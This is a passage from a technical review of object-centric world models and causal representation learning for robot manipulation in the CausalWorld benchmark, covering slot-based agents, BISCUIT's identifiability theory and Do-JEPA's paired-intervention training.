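1. A frozen SLATE encoder turns the image into slots. It starts from the slots of the previous image, so that each slot keeps following the same object.
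2. The agent samples several candidate actions, partly from its current policy.
3. A world model predicts the next slots for each candidate. For slot i it calculates node(sᵢ, a, Σⱼ edge(sᵢ, sⱼ, a)), where the edge network estimates the influence of each other slot and the node network combines these influences with the slot itself and the action.
4. Other networks estimate the reward and the later value of the predicted scene.
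5. The search drops the weaker candidates in stages and spends its remaining simulations on the better ones.

The search results also serve as training targets for the policy and the value estimates. Computation grows quickly with the number of slots because the edge network runs on every ordered pair of slots, and there are 20 pairs for five slots and 90 for ten.

ObjectZero learned to reach faster than ROCA, Yoon and colleagues' agent, two other object-centric agents and DreamerV3, a world-model agent that does not separate objects. It did only about as well as EfficientZeroV2. That comparison is the most informative because ObjectZero is built on EfficientZeroV2's code and uses nearly the same settings and the same kind of search, but EfficientZeroV2 encodes the whole image with a convolutional network. Replacing that network with slots brought no clear gain on this task, even though ObjectZero's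 encoder was pretrained on a million images from the environment. The learning curves are averaged over three seeds, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Weighting the relevant objects

Two newer agents also learn which slots to attend to. STICA, by Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, learns its slots from scratch during training. It had only 100,000 steps of practice, and its success rates on the reaching task, averaged over three runs, come with exact figures:

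| Agent | Separate objects? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| STICA | yes | 0.867 |
| TWM | no | 0.772 |
| DreamerV3 | no | 0.697 |
| TD-MPC2 | no | 0.590 |

STICA extends TWM, so the first two rows give a fairly direct comparison, and the object-based agent did better. But the slots may not account for most of the improvement. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of STICA on two tasks from another benchmark, they found that the object-centric world model alone added only a little, while a mechanism they call causal attention added much more.

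Causal attention gives each slot a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the attention the slot receives by that score. If two cubes would otherwise get equal attention but have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets nine times as much as the second.

The name is misleading in a benchmark about interventions. Nishimoto and Matsubara say they do not mean causality in the sense of causal inference. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mechanism in an agent called COMET and describes the scores as learned relevance weights. A researcher could use CausalWorld to test whether the scores are causal by moving one distractor cube at a time, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the best action changes more for cubes with high scores. Neither study did this.

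Early in training, COMET had a higher average score across eight tasks, including reaching, than the other agents in the comparison. The reaching task may now be too easy to separate the best agents, since at least one agent had a 100% success rate on it within 500,000 steps.

### Three fingers and a push

Wang and Jin tried to train three-finger pushing from images with several approaches, including Yoon and colleagues', but these failed. Changing the number of images, the preprocessing and the camera views did not help, nor did using images from successive moments. Wang and Jin think the fingers are too small in the image for the agent to determine the joint positions, and that three fingers have too many possible combinations of positions.

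This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One check would be to train a small network to predict the nine joint angles from the slots, much as Träuble and colleagues tested their encoders. Another would be to give the agent the joint angles along with the images, as Träuble and colleagues did for their one-finger pushing agents.

Agents that use slots can also push objects with other robots, but slots have helped less there. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a cube, Ugadiarov and colleagues found that ROCA learned more slowly than DreamerV3, which they attribute to poorer slots. Vakhitov and colleagues report only moderate results for COMET on the same task, probably because the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in one slot. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a similar error in a hammer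 task, where the hammer's slot also included a brown box. Even so, its object-centric model outperformed all the others on every real-robot task.

### What the reaching scores leave untested

Most of the reaching scores come from the conditions in which the agents trained, with the cubes in new places but within the range used in training. The closest CausalWorld protocol is P4, which draws new block poses from space A.

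The exception is a small test of ROCA with new colours for the distractors. Success fell from 0.975 to 0.850, so the agent failed six times as often. The test covered three trained agents with 100 episodes each, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. ROCA therefore fell short of CausalWorld's standard of equal performance after an intervention. The standard is fair here because the target stayed the same and the new colours did not make it harder to reach. Ugadiarov and colleagues did not separate colours new to the policy from colours new to the encoder, so either component could have caused the drop.

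None of these studies changed mass or friction in the reaching task. A cube's mass would hardly matter here, as in Träuble and colleagues' reaching task, but the mass of the finger's parts could, because a heavier finger might respond differently to the same command.

Of the variables that nobody tested separately, cube size would be the most useful to test. The cubes varied in size during training, but no study reports results for sizes outside the training range. A larger distractor blocks more of the finger's path, and a larger cube can look closer to the camera than it is. A test with cubes from space B would show whether the agents can still judge distance and steer around obstacles.

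## Recovering causal variables from images of the robot

A slot separates one cube from the others, but its vector still mixes the cube's colour, size and position. Causal representation learning aims to give each variable that drives the scene its own number or group of numbers. In *BISCUIT*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023) tried to learn such variables from recordings of the CausalWorld robot touching objects. They could check the result against the true values held in the simulator.

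### Why images alone are not enough

An encoder can store a cube's position p and colour c separately, or as p + c and p − c, as in the earlier example. A decoder can reconstruct the same image from either pair, so training the encoder only to reproduce images does not favour p and c over the mixed pair, and more images of the same kind will not change this.

The disentanglement scores in Träuble and colleagues' study measure whether a trained encoder happened to separate the variables. Identifiability is a property of the problem, and it holds when no other set of variables could have explained the data equally well.

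Let C = (C₁, …, C_K) be the true variables and g the function that turns them into an image, X = g(C). The variables are identifiable if every other model that gives the images the same probabilities has an observation function g̃ with

g = g̃ ∘ T ∘ π,

where π changes the order of the variables and T transforms each one separately in a reversible way. The learned variables can therefore come in a different order and on different scales. Friction might turn up as the fifth number, and as its logarithm, because anyone can convert a logarithm back. But no learned number may mix friction with position.

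### A switch for every variable

BISCUIT, short for Binary Interactions for Causal Identifiability, gets the missing information from the robot's actions. It assumes that each variable has two mechanisms, one for when the robot leaves it alone and one for when the robot touches it. An on/off switch selects between them:

p(Cᵗ | Cᵗ⁻¹, Rᵗ) = Πᵢ p(Cᵢᵗ | Cᵗ⁻¹, Iᵢᵗ), with Iᵢᵗ = fᵢ(Rᵗ, Cᵗ⁻¹).

Here Rᵗ is the robot's action at step t, and Iᵢᵗ is the switch for variable i, either 0 or 1. The model receives Rᵗ but must infer what the variables are and which ones an action affects. The switch can depend on the previous state because a finger movement hits the cube only if the cube is in the way.

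These switches differ from Sontakke and colleagues' binary codes, which reduce a property such as mass to "high" or "low". In BISCUIT only the touch is binary, and the variable itself can take any value.

A two-variable example shows why the switches help. Suppose C₁ and C₂ each have a mean of 0 when untouched and 1 when touched, plus Gaussian noise of equal strength. Plotted against each other, repeated measurements form a round cloud. A round cloud looks the same after a rotation, so the noise gives no clue to where the true axes lie. The means do, as a rotation by 45 degrees shows:

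| What the robot touches | Mean of C₁ | Mean of C₂ | Mean of (C₁ − C₂)/√2 | Mean of (C₁ + C₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C₂ | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each true variable has two possible means, while each rotated variable has three. One on/off switch can produce only two means, so a model with one switch per variable cannot fit the data along the rotated axes. Most other angles give four means. Only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees give two, and those just swap the variables or flip their signs.

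### What the theorem requires

For the general case, Lippe and colleagues prove that a model recovers the true variables, up to order and scale, if it meets three requirements:

1. It gives the images the same probabilities as the true system does.
2. Each variable has its own pattern of touches. No two variables may always be touched together, or always in exact opposition, and this must hold whatever the previous state was.
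3. Touching a variable has a sufficiently varied effect. Either it changes more than the variable's mean, for instance by also changing its spread, or the effect depends on the previous state in a different way for each variable.

To state the first option under the third requirement exactly, take the difference between the log-probabilities of a value c with and without a touch:

Δ(c) = log p(c | touched) − log p(c | untouched).

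The second derivative of Δ must be nonzero somewhere. For two Gaussians with the same spread, Δ is a straight line, so the condition fails. The example above fails it for this reason, and it also fails the alternative condition because a touch adds 1 whatever came before. The example still works, but only because rotations are the only alternatives it includes.

The proof also assumes that the image shows every variable, so that two different states never look the same, and that no unmodelled cause affects several variables at once.

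The earlier example of heavy blocks painted red breaks the second requirement, because colour and mass change only together.

How many different actions does this take? With m actions, a variable's touches form a row of m zeros and ones, which gives 2ᵐ possible rows. Two of them are useless because the switch never changes. The remaining rows form pairs that differ only in the meaning of 0 and 1, so 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 distinct patterns are left. The smallest m that provides K patterns is

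⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Seven variables need four actions, which provide exactly seven patterns:

| Action | Variables it touches |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

An eighth variable would need a fifth action. Some earlier methods need at least 2K + 1 different actions, or 15 for seven variables.

The low minimum applies if the same few actions produce distinct patterns in every state, as happens when touches don't depend on the state. A movable cube makes touches depend on the state, because a movement that hits the cube in one position misses it in another. In the worst case, each state could need its own set of actions.

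Lippe and colleagues tested the minimum number of actions on a simpler benchmark, in which a robot arm touches coloured tiles. BISCUIT almost perfectly recovered six variables from four sets of touches and nine variables from five. The set-up also seems to have included places where the arm touched nothing, which would bring the total to one action more than the minimum.

### How the model learns

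For the CausalWorld recordings, BISCUIT learns in two stages. First, an autoencoder learns to compress each observation into 32 numbers and redraw it from them. Then it stays fixed while a second set of networks learns to rearrange those numbers:

1. A reversible network, called a normalizing flow, turns the 32 numbers into 32 new ones without losing information.
2. For each new number, a small network takes the robot's action and the previous state and outputs a switch value. The output is gradual at first and becomes more like an on/off switch as training goes on.
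3. Another small network takes the switch value and the previous state and predicts the mean and spread of the number's next value.
4. Training adjusts all these networks to make the recorded sequences as probable as possible.

There are many more numbers than true variables because a user would not normally know how many variables to expect. The surplus numbers should end up carrying no information.

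### A version of CausalWorld with visible friction

The dataset has 200 training sequences and 25 test sequences, each with 1,000 frames of three fingers and one cube. It defines seven causal variables:

| Variable | What triggers a change |
|---|---|
| Colour of each fingertip (three variables) | that finger touches the cube |
| State of the cube (position, rotation and velocity) | any finger touches the cube |
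| Friction of the floor | all three fingers touch the floor |
| Friction of the stage | the first joint of every finger turns past a threshold |
| Friction of the cube | the fingers touch in the centre of the arena |

The cube moves according to the simulator's physics, but the colours and frictions follow an invented rule. Without a touch, each keeps 95% of its previous value and gains a little Gaussian noise. A touch replaces the value with a random one that is independent of the old one. On the dataset's internal scale, an untouched value of 2 drifts to about 1.9, while a touched one lands between −1.1 and 1.1 half the time. A touch changes the spread as well as the mean, so these six variables meet the theorem's third requirement by design.

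The model receives images from three cameras, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Each image has three colour channels and a fourth that shows how the cube has moved since the previous frame. The action consists of the nine joint angles at the current step and the previous one, 18 numbers in total.

In ordinary CausalWorld, touching a cube does not change a fingertip's colour, and friction is invisible. Lippe and colleagues display each friction value as the colour of the object it belongs to. The theorem requires different states to look different, and two states that differ only in friction could look identical if friction were not visible in some way. The motion channel makes velocity visible for the same reason.

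BISCUIT can therefore infer friction from a colour. Arana-Catania and Guo studied the harder problem of inferring it from how the cube slides. Mass is not among the seven variables. For BISCUIT to recover it, the cube would have to be coloured according to its mass, or the model would need whole sequences instead of single frames.

### How well it recovered the variables

The main measure is R², the share of a true variable's variation that a learned variable accounts for. Lippe and colleagues pair each true variable with the learned variable that best matches it, then report two averages. The matched score is the average R² within pairs and should be 1. The mismatched score is the average of each true variable's highest R² with any learned variable outside its pair, and should be 0.

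They compared BISCUIT with three earlier methods that also use the robot's action, on CausalWorld and on iTHOR, a simulated kitchen with 18 causal variables. Each score is an average over three seeds:

| Method | CausalWorld, matched | CausalWorld, mismatched | iTHOR, matched | iTHOR, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISCUIT | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| DMS | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| LEAP | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
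| iVAE | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

BISCUIT's result on CausalWorld is nearly perfect, but the gap between it and its rivals overstates the value of the switches. The rivals' redrawn pictures left out the cube and the colours of the fingertips, so these methods had lost most of the variables before they could separate them. All three had matched scores of roughly 2/7, or about 0.29, which is what a method would get if it captured only the floor and stage colours. Their perfect mismatched scores mean little, since a variable that a method hasn't recorded can't show up in the wrong number.

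The baselines were variational autoencoders, whose training loss penalizes the information they keep. BISCUIT's autoencoder was trained without this penalty in its first stage. Training the baselines in the same two stages would have made the comparison fairer.

Other results suggest that the switches do matter. In the kitchen, the other methods reconstructed the images mostly well but still mixed the variables together. With the six coloured tiles, where poor reconstruction was less of a problem, BISCUIT had a matched score of 0.99, compared with 0.63 for the next best method. The noise in the tile benchmark violates the assumptions of iVAE and LEAP but mostly satisfies those of DMS, so DMS is the more informative comparison.

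In the kitchen, BISCUIT failed to separate the state of an egg from that of a plate. The two states are strongly linked because the robot can hold only one of the objects at a time and they can't occupy the same place.

### Which touches it detected

The learned switches should also match the real touches. Lippe and colleagues measured this with F1, as Arana-Catania and Guo did for their labels:

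| Switch | F1 |
|---|---|
| Friction of the stage | 0.97 |
| Friction of the floor | 0.95 |
| Friction of the cube | 0.93 |
| State of the cube | 0.72 |
| Colours of the fingertips | 0.45 to 0.50 |

The low scores for the fingertips are still far better than guessing. Collisions happen in only about 5% of frames, so a switch that was always on would score about 0.1. Lippe and colleagues attribute most of the errors to switches that sometimes turn on a frame too early.

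There must be other errors too, such as missed collisions or false alarms. If a switch turned on one frame early and stayed on until the collision ended, its F1 would be at least 0.67, even for collisions that last a single frame.

One likely cause is that the friction switches depend only on the robot's pose, which the model receives exactly. To predict a collision, the model must also infer where the cube is and whether the finger will reach it.

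Pushes also don't fit the theory well. A fast push from the left and a slow push from the right send the cube in different directions, but the model represents both as a touch, using a single on/off variable. BISCUIT still recovered the cube's state, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumptions.

The setup also violates the theory's assumption that the action affects the image only through the causal variables, because the robot's fingers are visible. Lippe and colleagues therefore gave the joint angles directly to the decoder, so that the learned variables did not have to encode the robot's pose.

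### What a robot could do with the variables

Lippe and colleagues did not train a policy on these variables, so the R² of 0.97 is not evidence that a robot would push a cube better or cope better with a new colour or a rougher floor. They leave the benefits for complex tasks to future work. There is reason for caution, because Träuble and colleagues' encoders separated the factors almost perfectly, with no clear benefit to their reaching and pushing policies.

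The theorem also describes what happens with enough data from one system. It does not guarantee that the encoder will encode an unfamiliar image correctly, and colours new to the encoder hurt Träuble and colleagues' policies most. The dataset could be used to test this if somebody recorded a second version with colours and frictions from outside the training range.

*Language Agents Meet Causality* (2024) builds on BISCUIT to create a world model that an agent uses for planning. Actions are given as written descriptions, such as a gripper shifting slightly to the right, and the agent needs no information about which variables they affect.

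### Do such methods work outside their own data?

The data suit BISCUIT partly because the people who developed the method also made the data. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, argue that researchers throughout the field have this conflict of interest. They instead tested three methods on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. Five settings determine the picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters.

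None of the three methods consistently recovered the five settings. One was CITRIS, a predecessor of BISCUIT by some of the same researchers, which has an easier task because its training data are labelled with the variable changed at each step. Its matched score was 0.09 and its mismatched score was 0.62. The images did contain the information, since an ordinary network trained with the true settings as labels could recover them reliably.

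CITRIS did about as badly on clean synthetic pictures of the tunnel as on real ones, so camera noise was not its main problem. Noise seems to have been decisive for another of the methods, whose average correlation with the true settings was 0.89 on the synthetic pictures and 0.29 on the real ones.

Gamella and colleagues did not test BISCUIT, so their results do not show that it would fail too. They also used the variant of CITRIS that learns to reconstruct images and separate the causal variables at the same time, while BISCUIT's CausalWorld result came from training in two stages. But success in a simulator with clean images and invented colour rules is weak evidence that a method would work with a real camera.

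### Later methods and datasets

The CausalWorld recordings have been public since June 2023, but no later methods appear to have published scores on them. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers a larger alternative benchmark, with about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames, including scenes of robotic manipulation. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses CausalVerse to compare training objectives because real-world data rarely come with the true variables.

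Newer theory relaxes BISCUIT's restriction to on/off switches. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that a model that predicts the next representation, without reconstructing the image, can recover each variable up to order and scale if different actions change the system in sufficiently different ways. This could suit pushes of varying speed and direction better, but it requires 2K + 1 suitable actions, as some of the earlier methods do.

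Their experiments also show that a representation can keep nearly all the information about the true variables without separating them. In one simulated environment, a network could reconstruct the true state from a competing model's representation with an R² of 0.989, but the average correlation between that model's individual numbers and the true variables was only 0.485. This might not matter for a policy, which can learn to unmix the numbers, but a researcher who wants to change one variable and leave the rest alone could not use them.

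Liu and colleagues then trained their model on recordings of three kinds of robot and tested it on two others. Its predictions 20 steps ahead still had an R² above 0.90. This score measures how well the predictions match the model's own encoding of what happened, so it doesn't show whether the model encoded the new robots correctly.

*ROPES* (2025) applies the same ideas to the robot's body. It aims to recover joint angles from images, without angle labels, by moving one joint at a time. Moving a joint is a more natural intervention than recolouring a fingertip, because a real robot can do it with its own motors. *ROPES* also addresses the problem that may have caused Wang and Jin's image-based agents to fail.

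*CausalWAM* (2026) provides the closest link between identifiability and a robot's performance, though its goal is more modest. Its theorem separates the variables that cause an expert's actions, as a group, from irrelevant ones such as the tablecloth, but does not distinguish the variables within the group. It needs only recorded demonstrations, not interventions. Adding a version of the idea to an existing robot model raised overall success in two simulated test suites, one of them LIBERO, and on a real robot arm. In most of the frames examined, the added component concentrated on the object being moved and its target. But the practical version only approximates the theorem's condition, so the robot may have benefited from attending to fewer things, whether or not it had identified the true causes.

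## World models trained on paired interventions

BISCUIT learned which variables a robot's touch changes, but a robot choosing between two pushes also needs to know how their effects on the block would differ. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) trained world models to predict that difference, using pairs of simulator runs that started from exactly the same moment but had different first commands.

### How a background pattern gets the credit

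A world model usually learns from recordings to predict what comes next, given the current image and the action. This training does not separate what the action caused from what just happened at the same time.

Suppose a robot tries 100 pushes. In 50 the finger hits the block and moves it, and in the other 50 it misses. The wall behind the block is striped in 45 of the hits and 5 of the misses, perhaps because someone changed the wall and the pushing program on the same day. The stripes don't affect the block, but guessing from them whether it will move would be right 90 times out of 100.

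The real cause is whether the finger is in line with the block, which is hard to see in a small image. Suppose the model classifies this correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the wall. When the two clues conflict, the wall is right nine times for every four times it is wrong, so the model makes the fewest errors by following the wall.

On similar recordings, this model is right 90% of the time, more often than it could be using the finger alone. If the stripes appear with the misses instead of the hits, it is right 10% of the time. If the finger had been clearly visible, using the wall would have done little to improve the model's predictions.

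### Predicting vectors instead of pictures

Resani and Shi's CausalWorld models follow the design that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced. An encoder turns each image into a vector z of 192 numbers. A predictor takes the recent vectors and the action and outputs the next vector, ẑ. The model never draws the next image. Its error is the distance between the predicted vector and the encoding of the image that actually followed:

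L_pred = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

The encoder could reduce this error to zero by giving every image the same vector. To prevent that, Maes and colleagues add a penalty that projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each one form a bell curve, which identical vectors would not. However, a model with useful vectors can still follow the stripes.

Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, tried to make such models learn how objects affect one another. They hid the recent history of some objects during training, so the model had to infer it from the others. This raised accuracy on counterfactual questions about videos of colliding objects from 47.7% to 68.8%. But hiding an object changes only the model's input, not the recorded events, so the stripes are still correlated with the hits. Nam and colleagues use "causal" for predictive links from past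 to future and do not claim to identify causes.

### Two futures from one saved moment

Do-JEPA changes what happens in the simulator:

1. The program saves the simulator's full state, including contacts between objects and the state of the random-number generator.
2. It runs the simulator with an action a and encodes the resulting images.
3. It restores the saved state and runs the simulator again with a reference action, a₀.
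4. It subtracts the second future from the first, which gives the effect of taking a instead of a₀: Δz = zᵃ − zᵃ⁰.
5. The model predicts both futures from the same starting images, and the program subtracts these predictions in the same way.

The effect loss is the average squared distance between the predicted and the true difference:

L_Δ = mean ‖Δẑ − Δz‖².

The block's mass, the floor and the background are the same in both runs, so only the action can explain the difference. This is a counterfactual in the earlier sense, but the simulator restores the hidden quantities, so nobody has to infer them. CausalCF's pseudocode apparently did not reposition the robot before recording the alternative future. Resani and Shi checked that replaying a run reproduced it exactly.

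The model still has to predict each future. Its total loss is

L_pred(a) + λ L_pred(a₀) + α L_Δ,

plus the penalty against identical vectors, where λ and α are weights. An invented example, in millimetres of block movement, shows what the extra term does:

| | Action a | Reference a₀ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True movement | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Model 1 predicts | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Model 2 predicts | 14 | 2 | 12 |

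Model 2 predicts each future more accurately, with squared errors of 4 + 4 = 8 against 9 + 9 = 18 for Model 1. But its predicted difference between the futures is off by 4, for a squared error of 16, while Model 1's is exact. With λ and α both equal to 1, Model 1 has the lower total loss, 18 against 24. With α at 0.25, Model 2 has the lower total, 12 against 18. An error that is the same in both futures adds nothing to the effect loss, so a model can get better at predicting effects while getting worse at predicting where the block will be.

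### A control with the same data

Training on pairs gives a model two runs from each saved moment, and the second run might help even if it is never compared with the first. To control for this, Resani and Shi trained another model on both runs as ordinary examples, with α set to 0, so the two models differ only in the effect loss.

In another experiment, on a simulated task called Push-T with a T-shaped block, the full version of Do-JEPA beat the paper's own version of object hiding on all six measures, with 30% lower prediction error. But the control's prediction error was lower still, and Do-JEPA's error in predicting effects was 6.5% higher than the control's. The extra data can therefore account for the whole advantage over hiding objects on those two measures.

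### Pushing from images with a misleading cue

The CausalWorld version uses the Pushing task and 64 × 64 pixel images. The two runs in each pair differ only in the first joint command, which moves the joints by the same amount but in the opposite direction in the second run. The "effect" therefore compares two opposite movements rather than movement with standing still. A pair counts as responsive if the choice of command shifts the block by at least 2 mm, and as non-responsive if the shift is no more than 0.5 mm. Resani and Shi dropped the pairs in between.

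In training, a visual cue with no influence on the physics goes with the effect on the block, like the stripes in the example. The test sets change the cue, the physics or both:

| Data | Correlation of cue with effect | Mass and friction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | about +0.9 | space A |
| Visual test | about −0.9 | space A |
| Physics test | 0 | space B |
| Combined test | about −0.9 | space B |

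Each dataset has 6,000 training pairs and 1,500 pairs for each test. In this benchmark, blocks weigh at most 44 grams in space A and at least 46 grams in space B, so every block in the physics and combined tests is heavier than any block in training.

As Resani and Shi acknowledge, the physics test also removes the correlation between the cue and the effect, so it does not test physics alone. Comparing the visual test with the combined test better isolates the change in physics, because both reverse the cue and only the combined test changes mass and friction.

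### The answer leaked into the first version

The first version of this benchmark revealed which pairs were responsive. The data collection program searched for responsive and non-responsive pairs separately and rejected scenes that did not produce the kind it was searching for. As a result, the fingers started about one standard deviation closer to the block in responsive pairs than in non-responsive ones.

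Resani and Shi found the leak by training a classifier on the starting geometry and other details of how each sample was drawn, but not on the outcome. Its AUROC was 0.834, meaning it would score a random responsive pair above a random non-responsive one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Distance does affect whether a finger reaches the block, but a world model could have exploited the difference between responsive and non-responsive pairs without learning what the command does.

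They did not use that version's results as evidence, and rebuilt the data in a different order. The new program chose the scene and the action first, ran both futures and labelled the pair by its outcome. It then matched responsive and non-responsive pairs on their starting distances, in steps of 1 mm, and only then added the visual cue. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.50. This check rules out only shortcuts based on the details the classifier received, because something in the starting scene and the action must still predict the outcome for there to be anything to learn.

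### Better on effects, worse on positions

Resani and Shi generated the rebuilt benchmark three times and trained a paired model and a control from scratch on each version. The table compares the paired model with the control, averaged over the three versions. Effect error covers only responsive pairs, and ordinary prediction error is the error in the block's predicted position.

| Test | Effect error | Sensitivity to the cue | Ordinary prediction error |
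|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 3.9% lower | 66.2% lower | 52.8% higher |
| Physics | 20.3% lower | 65.4% lower | 51.5% higher |
| Combined | 19.5% lower | 66.2% lower | 51.1% higher |

Effect error fell by about 20% in all three versions of the benchmark. Because it also fell in the combined test, the missing correlation in the physics test is unlikely to be the main reason for the reduction.

The visual test has the weakest result, although misleading cues motivated the method. Effect error fell by only 3.9%, and in only two of the three versions. One likely reason is that subtraction cancels only what the cue adds equally to both futures. In the training data, the cue also predicts the size of the difference between them, so a model trained on differences can still use it.

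The 66% reduction in sensitivity needs similar caution. Resani and Shi changed the cue, kept the scene and action fixed, and measured how far the predicted effect moved in the model's vector space. This distance does not necessarily correspond to physical distance. In Push-T, the full version of Do-JEPA was 20% less sensitive than the control in vector space, but slightly more sensitive once they converted its predictions into block movement.

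The paired model might also simply predict smaller effects. That would make it less sensitive to the cue and could help with heavier blocks, which tend to move less under the same push. The predicted directions improved only a little under changed physics, and in only two of the three versions, so better directions do not obviously explain the 20%. Comparing predicted and true effect sizes would settle the question.

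The absolute errors are large for both models. On new data from the training conditions, the average effect error fell from 8.8 to 8.0 mm, while the position error rose from 15.1 to 22.8 mm. If a default 6.5 cm cube were off by 15.1 mm along one axis, its fractional success would be 0.77, and at 22.8 mm it would be 0.65. Both are well below the 0.9 that counts as solved. Some of the error may come from the separate read-out that converts vectors into positions.

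The paired model was also worse at predicting whether the choice of command would make any difference, with an AUROC of 0.82 against the control's 0.88.

How much ordinary prediction error rises is uncertain. When Resani and Shi trained three new pairs of models on a single version of the benchmark, effect error fell by 11% to 24%, and ordinary prediction error rose by 15% to 18% instead of more than 50%. That rise still exceeded the 10% limit they had set in advance, so they counted the test as failed.

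They also tried to reduce sensitivity to the cue more directly, by adding a loss that penalizes any change in the predicted effect when only the cue changes. This cut sensitivity by about another 46%, but made effect error 7% to 15% higher and ordinary prediction error about a third higher than with the effect loss alone. On CausalWorld, the full method therefore did worse than its simplest part. They think this happened because only two directions in the 192-number space carry nearly all the error in physical predictions, and a general penalty on the vectors does not protect those directions.

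### Adding the effect loss later

To find out what caused the drawback, Resani and Shi trained each finished control model for 2,000 more steps, once with the effect loss and once without. They also trained models from scratch with the weight α reduced from 1 to 0.25. The effect error figures cover the physics and combined tests.

| Training with the effect loss | Ordinary prediction error | Effect error | Sensitivity to the cue |
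|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, α = 1 | about 52% higher | about 20% lower | about 66% lower |
| From scratch, α = 0.25 | about 10% higher | about 13% lower | about 34% lower |
| Fine-tuning, α = 1 | 4% lower to 2% higher | about 13% lower | about 26% lower |

Fine-tuning removed the drawback and kept about two-thirds of the improvement under changed physics. It lasted only 2,000 steps, 5% of the original 40,000, so the effect loss had little time to reshape the encoder. A longer run might restore some of the lost improvement, but also some of the drawback. Resani and Shi chose these experiments after seeing the main results, so the experiments are weaker evidence than tests of a prediction made in advance.

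### Tracing an effect through several objects

Do-JEPA has other losses for finding which object an action touches first and how the effect spreads. The CausalWorld benchmark contains only one block and cannot test these losses, so Resani and Shi tested them on an artificial system of four objects in a ring, where each object affects the next.

In the first time step after an action, only the object it hits responds. A model trained on this early response found the right object in 99.95% of test cases. The order in which the objects responded then revealed all four links in the ring. Without that training, a model forced to choose a single entry point always picked an irrelevant variable.

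This worked only if the observations were frequent enough. In a similar system of six objects, the F1 score for recovered direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.549 when two stages of the effect occurred between observations. If A moves B and B moves C between two frames, the images look the same as if A had moved both. A causal graph of CausalWorld depends on the time scale in the same way.

### No test of control

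Resani and Shi tested only prediction in CausalWorld. No robot used these models to choose a push, so lower effect error is not evidence of higher fractional success.

In Push-T, fine-tuning on paired runs made planning worse. A released LeWorldModel planner succeeded in 94% of 50 episodes before fine-tuning and 54% after fine-tuning with the effect loss. The control, fine-tuned without that loss, succeeded in 58%, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning on the paired data. A small add-on that left the original model frozen avoided the drop but brought no improvement, with 87.7% success against 87.8% over 600 episodes. The fine-tuned CausalWorld models kept their prediction accuracy relative to the control, but the Push-T results show that this comparison can miss a large drop in planning success that affects both models.

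The choice of actions may also limit the method. In Push-T, models trained on an artificial mix of movements towards and away from the block predicted physical effects about 6% worse than the control when tested on an expert's natural movements. Models trained on natural movements did 13.5% better. Every CausalWorld pair compares two opposite first commands, but a planner often must choose between nearly identical movements.

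Work on other simulators confirms that good control does not always require accurate prediction. According to *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), agents such as DreamerV3 can earn high rewards even though their world models' predictions become inaccurate after only a few steps.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, describe the opposite problem. They took recorded actions and their results, then searched for slightly different actions that the model matched more closely to the same results. In the simulator, these alternatives produced outcomes further from the recorded ones. Penalising such cases in training raised LeWorldModel's planning success in Push-T from 81.0% to 83.2%, and a related model's success at moving a cube from 66.2% to 72.4%. The gains are modest, and repeated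 tests of a single trained model do not show how much they would vary between training runs. But the method requires only ordinary recordings, while Do-JEPA requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which a physical TriFinger cannot do.

A model can also learn only the differences between runs. In *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, Chen, Wang and Li (2026) trained one on synchronised runs and tested whether it could pick the best of five first actions for goals it had not trained on. In a simulated two-joint arm it was right 95.5% of the time, against 26.0% for an ordinary world model of the same size and 20% for guessing. For a two-legged walker the advantage almost disappeared, at 31.3% against 29.9%. The set-up favours learning differences, because every observation included 64 randomly drifting signals that were identical across runs, so subtracting one run from another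 cancels them. The model chose only the first action and the rest were random, so the experiment did not test control.

### A design for further tests

*WhatIf*, the November 2026 proposal for choosing actions by counterfactual prediction, names CausalWorld as a test environment but reports no results from it or any other simulator. Its planned experiments would compare training with and without paired runs, with separate results for mass and friction values inside and outside the training range.

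The paper contains a proof that helps explain why paired runs are useful. Suppose a left push moves half of all blocks 2 cm and the other half 8 cm, and the proportions are the same for a right push. Each block might move the same distance under both pushes, or the blocks that move 8 cm under one push might move 2 cm under the other. Recordings in which each block gets only one push look the same in both cases, as does the average difference between the pushes, which is zero. But switching pushes never changes the distance a block moves in the first case and always changes it by 6 cm in the second.

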